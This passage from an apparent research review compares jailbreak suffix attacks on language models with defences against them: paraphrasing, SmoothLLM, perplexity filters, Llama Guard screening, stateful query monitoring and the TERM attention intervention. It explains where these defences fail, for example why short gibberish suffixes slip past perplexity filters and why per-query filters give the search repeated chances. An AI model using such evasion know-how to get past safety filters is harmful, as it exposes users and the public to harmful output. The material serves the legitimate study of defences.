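| Paraphrasing | 25% | 46% | 98% |
| SmoothLLM | 56% | 89% | 99% |
| Perplexity filter | | | 87% |

In January, they tested each defence on suffixes that the search had found without that defence. They concluded that their attack withstood defences much better than COLD-Attack, but most of its lead already existed with no defence. Under paraphrasing, their attack kept 47% of its original success rate and COLD-Attack kept 39%. Under SmoothLLM, the figures were 91% and 88%.

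The January tests may also have been easier on the attack than real deployment would be. GPT-4 was instructed to paraphrase harmful text without refusing, whereas a real paraphraser could decline. SmoothLLM was designed to send several altered copies of a prompt and follow the majority, but the January description mentions only one copy. A majority vote would probably have changed little, since 89% of attacks succeeded with a single copy.

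In the later tests, the search sampled its targets through the defence, so it could adapt to the whole defended system. These tests are more realistic because a determined attacker would do the same. This adaptation probably explains much of the rise from 46% to 98% under paraphrasing, but perhaps not all of it, because the two versions also differ in their suffixes and definitions of success.

Scoring an attack by the best of many replies is a particular problem when testing defences that involve chance. SmoothLLM, for example, changes the prompt differently on each try, and a single failure is enough for the attack to count as successful.

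The perplexity filter did best of the three defences, though 87% of attacks still succeeded. Short suffixes help explain why so many got through. Suppose a 15-token request has an average negative log-likelihood of 3 per token, which is a perplexity of about 20. Adding 20 gibberish tokens that average 10 each raises the perplexity of the whole prompt to about 1,100. Adding only three raises it to about 65, a level the filter might have to allow to avoid blocking ordinary users. The filter could instead score short stretches of the prompt separately, so that normal text would do less to mask a strange ending.

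### Transfer to models the attacker can't inspect

The January version also tested the attack on two larger models, using only their replies and computing gradients on Llama 3 8B instead. The attack succeeded on 85% of requests to Llama 3 70B and 70% of requests to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Suffixes that the AdvPrefix attack had found on Llama 3 8B succeeded on 59% and 72%, respectively.

Xiu and colleagues' sampled-target search averaged 77.5%, against 65.5% for the other method, but the whole lead comes from Llama 3 70B, which belongs to the same family as the substitute. On Kimi K2, the two methods did about equally well, even though the sampled-target search could query that model as it ran. The results are therefore only weak evidence that sampled targets help against an unrelated model, though Xiu and colleagues conclude from the averages that their suffixes exploit patterns common to many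 models.

Llama 3 70B and Kimi K2 both have public weights, although this test did not use them. Neither Xiu and colleagues nor Geisler and colleagues tested the leading closed models of late 2026, so we can't infer from their results how those models would hold up.

### Training on varied openings

If a model learns to recover only from "Sure, here is", a search can target a different opening. *INSEP* therefore trains on varied openings, including formal and terse ones, numbered steps, headings and the start of a block of code. One of its test openings turns the request into a title, so the model seems to be partway through a document. This variety matters for sampled targets, which may begin in any format the model uses. However, the method is mainly meant to stop people from removing refusal by editing a model's weights.

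Training should probably cover more than the opening words of a reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* restored an internal signal of harm in models after prefilling had made them comply. Restoring it over the first half of the reply recovered as much refusal as restoring it throughout, but restoring it at the first token alone recovered only 9%.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports a defence that more than halved the average success rate of prefilling, but Llama 3 8B still complied 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. The paper suggests that models like this may also need explicit training on prefilled openings.

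These results come from prefilling. A sampled-target search has to find a prompt that makes the model produce the opening, so its success rates could differ. Xiu and colleagues suggest training directly on prompts from their attack, but their January paper does not test this.

### Screening replies

A developer can also check replies before users see them. The January results give a rough idea of how well this might work, because one of the judges, Llama Guard, can also serve as such a filter. If GPT-4 and Llama Guard scored the same replies, their totals put limits on how many harmful ones the filter would have missed:

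| Tested model and requests | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Flagged by Llama Guard | Harmful but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, AdvBench | 98% | 94% | 4–6% |
| Llama 3, HarmBench | 85% | 96% | 0–4% |
| Gemma, AdvBench | 99% | 75% | 24–25% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 88% | 44% | 44–56% |

Llama Guard would have stopped nearly all the successful attacks on Llama 3, but it would have missed at least half of those on Gemma with HarmBench. It would also have blocked some replies that GPT-4 rated acceptable, at least 11% of the total for Llama 3 on HarmBench. The search was not designed to get past the filter, so an adaptive attack might do better.

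Screening could also use the model's internal activity. *J-Anchor* (2026) tracked signals of harm and refusal as a model continued a prefilled harmful answer. The refusal signal faded to its level on harmless requests, but the harm signal stayed detectable. The method uses the signals from before the attack as a reference and restores the refusal signal where it has weakened, without further training. This substantially reduced the success of prefilling attacks in several model families.

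### Monitoring repeated queries

A search against a hosted model creates traffic that the provider can see. With the January settings, a search could generate up to 600 candidate replies and 200 test replies for one harmful request, all from closely related prompts. Xiu and colleagues recommend rate limits and monitoring to detect this, but neither can detect a search that someone runs on their own copy of an open model.

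A filter that judges each query separately gives the search a new chance with each query. A stateful defence groups related queries and builds up evidence about them. Researchers first developed this for image classifiers, where a series of nearly identical pictures was a strong sign of an attack. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) explains why language models are harder to protect. Ordinary users also send similar requests, so the defence has to decide whether a group is harmful, and it has to compare traffic across all accounts because an attacker may use several. The paper concludes that grouping similar queries won't be enough to prevent these attacks.

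### TERM

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend a model by adjusting its computation while it generates text. They call the defence "target-free" because it doesn't push the model in a preset internal direction, such as one associated with refusal. The name doesn't refer to target responses.

The method monitors attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. At one layer, it measures whether attention is more spread out during the reply than it was while the model read the prompt. It turns this into a control signal $C_t$ between 0 and 1, which rises if the difference persists, and multiplies the layer's contribution at recent tokens by

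$$\omega_t = \max(-1,\; 1 - \beta C_t)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. A small signal leaves the layer almost unchanged, and a larger one weakens its contribution and can eventually reverse it. Both the reversal and the comparison with the prompt matter. On Llama 3.1, removing the reversal lowered the share of attacks blocked from 97% to 42%. Without the comparison, the model refused 78% of harmless requests.

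The main tests used seven kinds of jailbreak and two sets of harmless requests that look sensitive:

| Model | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% → 97.0% | 5.6% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% → 98.4% | 5.0% → 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% → 89.3% | 13.7% → 6.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.7% → 63.3% | 8.7% → 11.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.7% → 68.4% | 4.7% → 4.0% |

The defence worked very well on the first three models, and Llama 3.1 kept about 94% of its normal generation speed. The defence helped much less on Qwen3 8B, and on Gemma 3 it also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

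None of the seven attacks that Dang and colleagues tested against TERM used sampled targets. TERM blocked all the prompts from one of them, GCG, on Llama 3.1, but circuit breakers had also looked nearly perfect against GCG with its usual target. Dang and colleagues used the same attack prompts for every defence, so no search was adapted to TERM, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work. A test with sampled targets would need to draw them from the model while TERM was running, then search for a suffix that worked on the defended model.
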